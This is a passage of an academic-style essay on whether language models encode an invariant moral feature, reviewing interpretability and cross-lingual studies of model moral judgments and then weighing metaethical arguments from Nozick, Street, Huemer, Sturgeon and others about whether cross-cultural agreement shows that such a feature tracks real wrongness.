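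The share was no larger on moral pairs than on the other norms. Averaged over the models, the ratio of the two was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads do affect moral answers. When Liga and colleagues disabled them, the models' preference for the better version fell by about 23% on moral pairs, but it fell by 28% on the other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that other researchers wrote, disabling the heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

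These heads would pass a test of constancy across wordings, because they play much the same role whether the prompt says "morally", "socially" or neither. Tests on moral prompts alone would therefore suggest a robust moral feature. But the heads also stay constant across changes that should matter to a moral feature, such as replacing cruelty to a child with rudeness to a host. When the prompt has no cue word, even winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question, engages them as much as the non-moral norms do. A moral feature has to stay the same when the wording changes and also change when the moral content is removed. Because these heads don't meet the second condition, they are better described as part of a general mechanism for calling things good or bad.

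A looser comparison would have hidden this. In one small model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the older moral prompts than on neutral ones. The neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words, so this doesn't show that nearly the whole network is moral. Averaged over the heads, the effect on moral prompts was 2.25 times the effect on those neutral prompts, but only 1.03 times the effect on prompts about other norms that also ended in "is morally".

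### Features that follow the word "morally"

The sparse autoencoder features had the opposite fault. Liga and colleagues found features that were active on moral prompts and quiet on neutral ones, and then swapped the last words of the two sets. These are the average activations of 91 such features in one model:

| Subject of the phrase | Ending in a neutral word such as "typically" | Ending in "morally" |
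|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

Changing the last word to "morally" multiplies the activation by 20 or more. When the last word is already "morally", changing the subject from neutral to moral raises the activation by only about half. The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders. Neutral phrases like the one about the harvest, followed by "is morally", produced 70 to 99% of the activation that moral phrases did.

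In ordinary text the word "morally" mostly appears near moral matters, so a feature that detects the word would correlate steadily with moral content in almost any collection of documents. The feature is spurious, like pasture in the photographs of cows, but only prompts that separate the word from the subject would reveal this. Labelling the feature by the texts that activate it most would probably not reveal it, because nearly all of those texts would be about morals.

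These findings are about autoencoders more than about models, because the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair (the median share of variance explained was 0.04). A genuinely moral feature could lie in what they missed. Other tests by Liga and colleagues suggest that the models do contain something specific to morality. When prompted with five example answers and a phrase followed by "is a matter of", all 14 models chose the same standard as the raters 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also wrote twin phrases with different victims, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs identified the moral twin 90% of the time.

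This information seems to contribute little to the verdict. Removing the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better moral option by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested, and had less effect on other verdicts. So these models encode that a matter is moral, but they reach the verdict mostly through mechanisms they use for every kind of good and bad. The evidence comes from short English phrases and from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The effect of the heads was also less consistent when a model had to choose between two options labelled A and B.

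### Whether moral concerns have something in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, reports a result that seems to favour a distinctively moral feature. He trained six classifiers on the hidden states of a small model, one for each of the five original concerns of moral foundations theory and one for liberty, a later addition. Each classifier learned a direction that separates sentences about its concern from neutral sentences on the same topic. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.26 over the pairs of moral directions, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment.

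The choice of comparison texts matters here too. When the non-moral concepts were all compared with the same neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this effect by pairing every sentence with its own neutral counterpart. But he points out that moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and that he has not ruled out emotion as the common element.

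The findings about heads suggest that the common element in Reblitz-Richardson's directions may be evaluation in general. All six moral concerns involve something good or bad, whereas tense and grammaticality have no reason to share anything. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from moral pairs and another from their other norms, each by subtracting the worse versions from the better ones, and the cosine between the two was 0.72 to 0.94. A fairer control would use six kinds of non-moral evaluation, such as bad manners and bad workmanship.

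Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, included such a control by contrasting moral violations with breaches of social convention. They built directions for five moral foundations from short invented scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, every direction separated the posts that expressed its foundation from the baseline. The separation was sometimes slight, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

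Steering along the directions shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. This is good evidence that the directions affect moral answers, but Yu and colleagues found that steering also shifted answers about political ideology and general values.

The directions were less stable under further training. Instruction training strengthened the separation for care in one Llama model and weakened all five separations in one Qwen model. In the Llama model, moral posts scored below the baseline on the supposedly moral direction in about a third of the layers before that training and in 4% of them afterwards. A claim that a model has a moral feature therefore needs to specify the layer and the stage of training.

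### When a judgment ought to change

Some changes of context should affect a moral judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing a gang's leader because nothing else will save the hostages. They then added a detail that made the benefit explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or put a member of the decision-maker's own family at risk instead of a stranger. They averaged over three ways of asking and both orders of the options to keep wording from influencing the result.

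Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift did not depend on how strictly a model had kept to the rules beforehand. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also shifted, but they responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to the stated benefit (8 points), while the models on average responded most to the stated benefit. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the added details as they did. Conversely, one older model agreed least with people on the originals among the six that Sauter and Schirmer list, but its shifts correlated relatively well with human ones for two of the three details.

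Whether a shift counts as a failure of invariance depends on whether the added detail is morally relevant. A strict follower of rules would say that none of the three details is. A utilitarian would say that the number of lives matters but not whose family they belong to. Many people think that parents owe more to their own children. So before running the test, a researcher has to take a moral position on which changes should affect the judgment. In the two-bit problem, how the examples were sorted also decided which feature passed, but sorting them didn't require an ethical view.

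### The same dilemmas in six languages

Changing the language looks like a cleaner test, since translation should preserve the moral content. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied a moral direction to models in five languages and found that their biases differed between languages, though the differences did not necessarily match those in human opinion. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave Atari and colleagues' questionnaire to four models in eight languages, and the answers varied a good deal.

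Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, ran a larger comparison with 13 open models in six languages. One of their data sets has human judgments collected separately in each language. The models' agreement with these judgments, measured by F1 score (from 0 to 1), was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If a model took on local moral views along with the language, it should do about equally well in all six. On another data set, which came from Chinese annotators, the models did not do best in Chinese. Russian scored highest (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

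The reasons given for the answers varied less across languages. Farid and colleagues had the model that scored best overall explain its judgments, and had a second model classify the explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs outcomes, was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgments but not the moral abstractions behind them.

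However, the explanations show only how often a type of reasoning occurs. This is the marginal kind of invariance, which even the green background had. A moral feature should also bear on the verdict in the same way in each language, and the evidence for that is weaker. Farid and colleagues counted words associated with each moral foundation in the dilemmas and tested whether the counts predicted that a model would permit the act. Words about authority predicted less permission in English, Russian and Chinese, and more in Arabic and Spanish. Words about care predicted more permission in four of the six languages. In the natively collected data, which measured people's own moral values instead, care did not predict the models' choices in any of the languages. Some of this instability may come from the measurement, since the word lists were translated from an English one.

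The low score in Hindi could mean that the models apply foreign moral views to Hindi speakers, or that they work less well in Hindi. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, give reason to suspect the second. They put 20 ordinary requests for advice, on subjects like health and business, to five models in six languages. Another model graded the answers and rated those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently lower. This wasn't just grader bias against Hindi text, because English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

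Language also changed the cultural setting of the advice, although the questions mentioned no culture. After Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, the grader could usually match them to the culture of the original language. Changing the language therefore changes both the model's competence and its cultural assumptions, so it is a poor intervention on either one alone.

### What translation preserves

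In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) tested whether moral content survives translation. He had a language model translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish, and trained classifiers to detect the five moral foundations in each version. He scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a post with the label above a post without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For care in the Reddit posts, the score was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Most gaps between the two languages were about 0.01 to 0.02, and the largest tended to be for authority.

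This shows that the clues behind the English labels remain after translation. It doesn't show that Polish readers would label the posts the same way, because the Polish versions kept the English labels. Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to real differences in how Poles express it, but this seems unlikely because the texts are machine translations of English posts.

Topic made much more difference than language. For care, accuracy was 0.85 on tweets about Hurricane Sandy and 0.77 on posts about American politics, but 0.51 on a collection of hate speech, which is no better than guessing. Translation never lowered accuracy for care by more than 0.03. A classifier of moral values that seems reliable in two languages may therefore be useless on a new topic.

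Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested whether the same internal feature works in several languages. They wrote dilemmas based on Chinese news reports, each with one option that upheld one of 12 official Chinese values, such as harmony or the rule of law, and another that sacrificed it for personal or short-term gain. Without steering, the models' support for the values depended on the language. One model scored an average of 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Xu and colleagues then computed directions from the Chinese texts and added them to the hidden state while the models answered in five other languages. Support for the values rose in all five.

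This result is the best evidence here that a value-related feature does the same thing in different languages, because it comes from an intervention. But every pair sets a public-spirited option against a selfish one, and the dilemmas were all translations of the same Chinese texts. Liga and colleagues found that a single direction shifts moral, non-moral and descriptive verdicts alike. The Chinese directions may have worked in Arabic because they made the models favour whichever option sounds better, without carrying over anything specific to harmony or the rule of law.

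### Languages within one network are not separate environments

Agreement across environments is evidence only if the results could have differed between them. Two societies that had little contact can reach similar moral views separately. But the six languages of a multilingual model share one set of weights, trained on one body of text that is often mostly English. If such a model gives similar reasons in Spanish and Russian, that is more like one bilingual person giving similar answers in both languages than like a Spaniard and a Russian agreeing.

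Galton's problem is therefore severe here. By the formula for related societies, six languages whose results have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure) count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent languages. Testing more models only partly helps, because developers train them on overlapping web text. When 14 models organize their verdicts in the same way, the pattern isn't a quirk of one network, but it could still come from their shared training text.

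Xu and colleagues' successful steering makes this problem worse. If a direction computed from Chinese works in Arabic, the network probably uses some of the same machinery for both languages. So the better a feature transfers between a model's languages, the less those languages count as separate tests of it.

Farid and colleagues reply that similar reasoning arose from largely different sources. They used a tool that searches a model's training data for passages matching its output word for word. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the model's English answers matched such passages, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. One large web crawl supplied over 70% of the matched documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about half for Chinese and only 18% for Russian. Of the documents matched to Chinese answers, 89% of those with a known web address were in Chinese.

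This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the model recites stock moral passages, at least in English. It is a much weaker answer to the suspicion of shared learning. A word-for-word search for a Russian phrase will return almost only Russian text, so the method itself makes the sources look local. It would also miss an English argument that the model had absorbed and then expressed in Russian, because the words would not match. Farid and colleagues caution that a matching document need not have caused the judgment. They also studied two different models, finding the similar reasoning in explanations by Qwen-3.5-27B but tracing the training text of OLMo-2-32B, which is primarily an English model.

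A stronger test would be to train separate networks, each on text from a single language community, and look for a feature that has the same relation to moral verdicts in all of them. The texts would still share translated scriptures, legal codes and news, so the networks would not be fully independent. But researchers could choose communities with less contact, or remove the translated material, and see whether the agreement weakens.

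## Whether an invariant moral feature would track something real

Suppose researchers find a learned feature that goes with judgments of wrongness in the same way in every culture, language and context they examine. Someone might argue from this that the feature tracks a moral property:

1. The feature has the same relation to moral judgments in every culture examined.
2. The best explanation is that the feature, like the people who make the judgments, responds to a moral property such as wrongness.
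3. So the feature tracks wrongness. It responds to wrongness because the wrongness is there, and it would have differed if the wrongness had.

The comparisons of societies support step 1 mostly for thin features, such as approval of helping kin. Step 2 depends on what else could explain the agreement. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Antirealists deny this, or deny that we could know such truths, so they need another explanation of the agreement.

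### Objectivity as invariance

The philosopher Robert Nozick's account of objectivity in *Invariances* (2001) would make the argument very short. He held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under a certain range of transformations. The New York Review of Books illustrates the idea with temperature scales. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first only in Celsius, so that relation depends on our choice of scale. But the gap between the second and third readings is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales (20 and 10 degrees in Celsius, 36 and 18 in Fahrenheit), so this relation is a fact about the temperatures.

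In a passage quoted by the bookseller Powell's, Nozick writes that invariance "is exactly what constitutes objectiveness". On this view, a moral feature that stayed the same under every relevant transformation would be objective by definition, so no argument from the best explanation would be needed. The difficulty is saying which transformations are relevant. A judgment that holds across all cultures may not hold across species, much as Hooke's law holds for small stretches of a spring but not for large ones.

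For ethics, Nozick had a different transformation in mind, in which the person acting and the person affected swap places. He thought ethics began as a way for people to cooperate for mutual benefit. According to The Mises Review's *A Substitute for Knowing* (2001), he called its first layer the ethics of respect, which forbids acts such as murder and enslavement. But having a function doesn't make a rule binding, and an article from the Mises Institute mentions war and slavery as things that have bad functions. Nozick therefore added that objective ethical truths have a kind of symmetry. The Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would have them treat us, stays the same after the swap.

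Checking whether a principle still holds when the parties swap places tests its content, whereas comparing cultures shows who accepts it. Members of every society might believe that their own group matters more than others, but that belief fails the first test. A principle can also be symmetrical even if nobody accepts it. So Nozick's remarks about ethics do not support an inference from agreement between cultures.

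### Many routes to one result

Step 2 gets better support from the scientific habit of checking whether a result is robust, meaning that several independent methods lead to it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) traced this habit back to Aristotle. He found it implicit in the old distinction between primary qualities, such as shape, which we can both see and feel, and secondary qualities, such as colour, which we can only see. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* discusses robustness as an argument for forms of scientific realism.

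Suppose ten detectors each have a 20% chance of giving a false alarm. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all ten do so at once is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a power surge that sets off every detector on the circuit, the chance of a unanimous false alarm is at least 1%. Adding a thousand detectors to the same circuit would not bring that chance below 1%.

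The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that a new method adds support for a result when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods left open. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that the particles were alive. Looking at more plants would not have tested this explanation, but Brown ruled it out by observing the same motion in powdered minerals. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the methods are models instead of experiments. When societies agree on a moral judgment, the account implies that we should ask which explanations of their agreement we could rule out by studying another society.

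### Values that moved in one direction

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) defends moral realism with evidence about how moral views have changed. He argues that societies around the world have become more liberal, in the broad sense of treating people as equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today. Many societies accepted slavery for most of their history, but every country has now outlawed it. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer finds similar trends in torture, women's suffrage, racial segregation and colonial conquest.

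Huemer rejects several antirealist explanations. Biological evolution is too slow, since racial segregation laws in the United States ended in the 1960s and no gene for racism disappeared in that decade. Cultural changes could explain a shift on one issue, but he thinks they leave it a coincidence that views on so many issues moved together, in nearly all societies and towards a single coherent outlook.

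His own explanation is that people can recognize moral truths by reasoning, though fallibly, as they recognize mathematical ones, but emotion and upbringing often mislead them. At any time, a few people understand morality slightly better than their neighbours and gradually persuade them. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists too.

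Huemer's argument fits poorly with the argument from constancy. He expects early societies to have agreed about morality no more than they did about the origin of the earth. He also says that the belief that one's own children matter more than other people looks like a bias that evolution produced. This belief is closely related to approval of helping kin, which is among the most constant judgments in the cross-cultural data. Most past societies rejected the values Huemer trusts. So a realist who uses both arguments has to explain why constancy is sometimes a sign of truth and sometimes a sign of bias.

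### What the labels record

The data behind step 1 contain descriptions of acts and people's judgments of them, but no separate record of whether the acts were wrong. So if a feature has an invariant relation to the target, that shows people judge alike. Similarly, Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that the relation between photographs and their labels is stable partly because people everywhere label pictures by looking at them. A network that learns from such labels learns what people call a cow. This does no harm, because people are nearly always right, and a vet or a DNA test can check whether the animal is a cow.

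People can also agree everywhere and be wrong. Before modern astronomy, almost everyone judged that the ground was at rest. The feature "nothing around me is sliding" would have predicted this judgment equally well in every culture. It tracked whether the observer was moving relative to the ground, which is something real, but not whether the earth moves. Astronomers corrected the mistake with a different kind of evidence, not with more of the same judgments.

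Ethics seems to have no equivalent of the DNA test or the telescope. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that we can test our evaluative judgments only against our other evaluative judgments, together with the non-evaluative facts. The judgments could still be true, and an invariant feature may well track something real about an act, such as injury to a victim. But the claim that the injury makes the act wrong goes beyond the data, however many cultures the data come from.

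### One species with shared problems

Human societies share a common biology, however different their languages and laws are. Street lists six judgments that are widespread across cultures, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should treat people well if they have treated us well, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish someone. She argues that people make these judgments rather than the opposite ones because ancestors who tended to protect their children and repay help left more descendants. She thinks selection indirectly influenced the judgments that people eventually put into words, by shaping simpler tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response. Chimpanzees seem to have these tendencies too.

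Charles Darwin made a similar point in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Street imagines that we had evolved more like lions, so that males often felt called on to kill offspring that were not their own. In either case, all human societies might agree about such killings as consistently as they now agree about helping kin.

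A realist can reply that evolution led us to moral truths, because creatures that could see what they had reason to do survived better. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with what she calls the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, moral judgments resemble the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, since they connect a situation with a useful response. She prefers this account for three reasons:

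- It is simpler, because it doesn't need moral truths as well as behaviour and its effects on survival.
- It is clearer. A predator eats an animal that fails to notice it, but it is hard to say what would happen to an animal that failed to notice a moral truth.
- It explains more, including tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse, and judgments that nobody makes, such as that we should scream at purple things.

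The realist could say instead that evolution had nothing to do with moral truth. Street replies that it would then be a remarkable coincidence if our judgments were mostly true, like setting out for Bermuda, letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and arriving there. Rational reflection can't easily correct for evolution's influence, because when we reflect we weigh some of our judgments against others, and evolution has influenced all of them.

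Street says her argument is conditional on evolutionary speculations, and philosophers have disputed the rest of it too. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Skarsaune looks for an indirect link between evolution and moral truth. If pleasure is usually good for us and pain is usually bad, then creatures that evolved to seek pleasure and avoid pain would end up with many true beliefs about what is good for them, even if the truth of those beliefs did not help them survive.

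Street disputes the example of pain. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. She suggests that a sensation counts as pain partly because the creature dislikes it, so its badness would depend on an attitude. Even if Skarsaune is right, the defence starts from a premise about what is good, so it cannot show from invariance alone that a feature tracks a moral property.

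Societies also face similar problems, such as how to divide a catch or stop a feud, and can arrive at similar norms by solving them separately. The seven cooperative norms of Curry and colleagues fit this explanation well. Even a perfect correction for Galton's problem would leave two explanations possible, because unrelated societies are still made up of humans and still face similar problems.

### Other causes of the liberal trend

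Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the trend Huemer describes also had common causes. The movements borrowed one another's arguments. For example, campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French, and the near-global support for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came out of negotiation within the United Nations. During the same centuries, many countries became richer, healthier and better educated, and traded and communicated much more with one another. If so, the separate trends were not independent, and it is less surprising that they moved together.

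Hopster also answers Huemer's claim that reasoning about morality needs intuitions of moral truth. Huemer thinks that only an intuition can lead someone who respects their own tribe to think that outsiders do not differ from its members in any way that matters. Hopster replies that people dislike inconsistency and often change their minds when someone points out that they treat similar cases differently. He concedes that this dislike doesn't determine the direction of change, because a person could also become consistent by respecting fewer people. To explain the direction, he adds lessons from history, such as those of Nazi rule in Europe.

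Hopster draws on Pleasants's historical research on slavery. Many people had questioned the morality of slavery long before abolition, which came once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. A new moral insight was therefore not enough to bring about the change.

The direction of the trend also depends on the period. In Slate Star Codex's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), one speaker points out that Western countries spent about five hundred years acquiring colonies and then fifty giving them up. In 1750, Huemer's method would have supported colonialism. Hopster agrees that the trend is weaker than Huemer suggests, but he doesn't consider it a fluke.

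Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, argues more generally that moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate about what is true. Realists and antirealists would both predict convergence from these causes. A realist can say that wealth, travel and debate removed obstacles to seeing moral truths, as better telescopes did for astronomers, while an antirealist can say they simply changed people's attitudes.

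Hopster thinks one piece of evidence does separate the two views. If moral discovery resembled mathematics, he would expect small groups of experts to have defended claims that were not obvious, but historically the pressure for change came mostly from groups demanding fair treatment for themselves. This counts against Huemer's comparison with mathematics, but less against realism in general, because the people who suffer an injustice may be the best placed to notice it.

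### Changing whether an act is wrong

According to step 3, the feature would have differed if the act's wrongness had. To test this directly, we would need an intervention in Woodward's sense, changing the wrongness and nothing else to see whether people's judgments change. Nobody can do this, because making a cruel act innocent requires changing something else about it. Nearly all philosophers accept that moral properties supervene on natural ones, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect, such as what someone did, why, or with what result.

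Gilbert Harman raised a related doubt in 1977. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed, we mention the proton to explain the observation, because it made the trail. Now suppose you see some children set a cat on fire, and you immediately judge that this is wrong. To explain your judgment, Harman argued, we only have to mention what the children did and your moral outlook. Saying that the act really was wrong would explain nothing more.

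Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 by asking whether you would have made the same judgment if the act had not been wrong. Because of supervenience, the children would then have had to be doing something different, such as stroking the cat, and you would not have condemned that. So your judgment does depend on the wrongness. Sturgeon added that people often give moral explanations, such as explaining what Hitler did partly by his moral depravity.

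Sturgeon's reply shows that supervenience does not rule out moral explanations. But to say what would have happened if the act had not been wrong, we must already know which natural features make acts wrong. Suppose people in every culture condemned all broken agreements and nothing else. On theory A, acts are wrong if they cause serious suffering, and on theory B, they are wrong if they break an agreement.

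| Act | Causes serious suffering | Breaks an agreement | People judge it wrong | Wrong on theory A | Wrong on theory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a trading partner's winter food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing a dinner after promising to come | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beating a slave | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lending a neighbour a tool | No | No | No | No | No |

An experimenter in that world who varied each natural feature separately would find that people's judgments depend on broken agreements but not on suffering. Those judgments track wrongness perfectly if theory B is true, but if theory A is true, people everywhere make the same two mistakes. The experiment gives the same results either way, so it cannot show which theory is true.

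Woodward's account raises a parallel problem about the mind. Many philosophers think that mental states supervene on brain states, so nobody can change a pain while keeping the brain exactly as it is. Michael Baumgartner argued that mental states would then cause nothing, on Woodward's definition of an intervention. Woodward replied that an intervention on a variable need not hold fixed what that variable supervenes on, because no experiment could do that.

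If we apply this to ethics, changing an act's wrongness means changing its natural features so that it is no longer wrong. Moral causes are then possible, and a moral variable might explain more than a detailed description does. People would condemn a beating whether it was done with a belt or a stick, so "it was cruel" may explain their judgment better than the exact details do, just as "it was red" explains the pigeon's peck better than "it was scarlet".

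Stopping the beating would change several variables at once, since the act would no longer be cruel, wrong, or of a kind that people condemn. We can separate "red" from "scarlet" with a crimson target, which is red but not scarlet. To separate "wrong" from "of a kind that people condemn", we would need a wrong act of a kind that nobody condemns, and a way to recognize it as wrong without relying on anyone's judgment.

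Huemer avoids the problem by accepting that injustice causes nothing and explaining abolition by a derivation instead. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to see that it is unjust. People tend to abolish practices they see as seriously unjust, so they would probably abolish slavery. But deriving a fact is not enough to explain it, as Woodward's flagpole example shows. The derivation also assumes that moral beliefs tend towards the truth, which is close to what step 3 is meant to establish.

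Huemer acknowledges that someone may doubt this assumption. He points out that mathematical facts cause nothing either, but we have reliable ways of learning them. The comparison shows that we can know things without causal contact with them, but not that moral judgment is an example of such knowledge.

### What kind of property wrongness could be

Naturalist realists, who hold that moral properties are natural properties much as water is H₂O, could base their theory of wrongness on the fact that moral norms help people cooperate. One of them might say that an act is wrong if it undermines people's ability to solve their problems of cooperation. People in every society who condemn cheating would then be responding to a real property, and researchers could intervene on it. The cooperative explanation of their agreement has so far looked like a rival to realism and counted against step 2, but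 on this view it would support that step.

Street objects that a naturalist has to justify the identification itself. Another naturalist could identify wrongness with causing suffering, and we would consult our moral judgments to choose between the two identifications. Sturgeon, a naturalist, accepted that the identification would have to come partly from our best moral theory. We would then have to ask again whether evolution led our moral judgments to the truth.

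Cooperation can also serve bad ends. Where respect for property extended to slaves, a rule that runaways must be returned could help owners cooperate. A naturalist can answer that we should count everyone's cooperation, including the slaves'. That seems right, but it is a moral premise that many cultures have rejected, so it does not come from the invariance data.

A response-dependence theorist accepts the same data but denies that wrongness is independent of us. The usual model is colour. On one view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal human observers in ordinary light. Tomatoes really are red, and a person can be wrong about a colour in bad light, but different things would have been red if human eyes had been different. In the same way, an act might be wrong if normal, well-informed people would disapprove of it. This theory needs the agreement between cultures, because without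 it there might be no normal human response. It also fits Wimsatt's contrast between shape and colour, because we can check a shape by both sight and touch, but all the evidence about wrongness so far comes from human approval and disapproval.

By the definition in step 3, a feature could track wrongness of this kind. Whether that counts as tracking something real depends partly on what we mean by "real", but the theories also disagree about other possible worlds. If wrongness depends on whatever responses a creature has, Darwin's bee-like people would be right to think they had a duty to kill their brothers. Some theorists avoid this result by tying wrongness to the responses humans actually have. Street replies that the bee-like people could tie it to their own responses, and that no further standard would favour either group. She therefore counts such views as antirealist, even though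 they allow moral claims to be true.

### Whether variation would show the opposite

Disagreement, like agreement, may not settle whether a moral property is real. John Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between moral codes give some support to the claim that there are no moral facts. He granted that scientists disagree too, but thought that their disagreements come from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes reflect different ways of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), philosophers often read this as an inference to the best explanation, though that reading is open to question. On that reading, Mackie's argument has the same form as the argument for realism and the same weakness, because other explanations are available.

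A moral relation can be real and still have a narrow range of invariance. Suppose it is wrong to keep surplus food for yourself where a bad harvest can starve your neighbours, but not where the shops are full. A test that covered both places would reject the rule against keeping surplus food, although the rule may be correct where harvests can fail.

Another explanation is that some moral properties may be relations between an act and its circumstances. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people, and neither fact is a matter of opinion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a society that accepts polygamy and one that rejects it may both be right if each judgment applies only to the society that makes it. If the societies' conditions differ, both judgments might follow from shared principles. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, says that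 moral truths that hold only locally are consistent with his view, Robust Realism.

A realist who freely explains differences in verdicts by differences in circumstances could fit any pattern of verdicts. Adding "for people here" to every verdict makes disagreement disappear, just as "grue" makes a change of colour disappear. To avoid this, the realist has to say in advance which circumstances matter, and then check whether verdicts change when those circumstances do.

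John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for a disagreement that such explanations could not account for. They relied on Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett's research into why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many settlers in the South came from herding families, who could protect their cattle by being known for violent retaliation. Doris and Plakias saw no sign that Northerners or Southerners lacked some non-moral fact or were reasoning badly, and they tentatively concluded that the disagreement might persist even under ideal conditions.

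*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) examines the same case and notes that Cohen and Nisbett's theory treats honour norms as a socially adaptive deterrent. This suggests a relational reply, that retaliation may have been justified for a herder with no police to call but unjustified for a descendant who kept the same attitude in a town with police.

Doris and Plakias also discussed a case called the Magistrate and the Mob, in which officials can prevent a deadly riot by punishing an innocent person. In a survey they cited, Chinese participants were less likely than Americans to condemn the officials. Robson (2022) argues that responses to such cases show partiality and other defects that ideal judges would not have.

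Other critics object that most people reflect little on their moral views, so differences like the one between North and South might not survive systematic reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* in support of this objection. If the objection is good, it also weakens the case for realism, because researchers who record unreflective agreement in sixty societies have not shown that the agreement would survive reflection either.

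### What a new environment would show

Brown's powdered minerals were useful because the rival explanations implied different results for them, and a new environment for testing a moral feature should meet the same standard. Each row of the table gives one explanation of why a feature, such as whether an act helps kin or cheats a partner, has so far had the same relation to moral judgments everywhere. The middle columns show whether the relation should hold in three further environments under that explanation, and the last column marks the rivals with the same predictions.

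| Explanation | A human society with no outside contact | Beings who evolved differently but share our problems of cooperation | Beings who evolved differently and never need to cooperate | Predicts the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral property independent of attitudes | Holds | Holds, if they can detect the property | Holds, if they can detect the property | Cooperative function, in the first two environments |
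| Evolved response | Holds | Fails, unless selection favoured the same response | Fails | Response-dependence, in all three |
| Cooperative function | Holds | Holds | Fails | Moral property, in the first two environments |
| Shared text or teaching | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Evolved response, mostly, in the last two environments |
| Response-dependence | Holds | Fails, unless selection favoured the same response | Fails | Evolved response, in all three |

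Researchers can only approximate the first environment, for example by studying isolated societies or training a language model only on the writing of one community. If the relation still held, that would be strong evidence against the shared-text explanation, which is a serious one for the agreement between languages within a single model. But the other four explanations all predict that the relation would hold, so the result would not favour a moral property over an evolved response.

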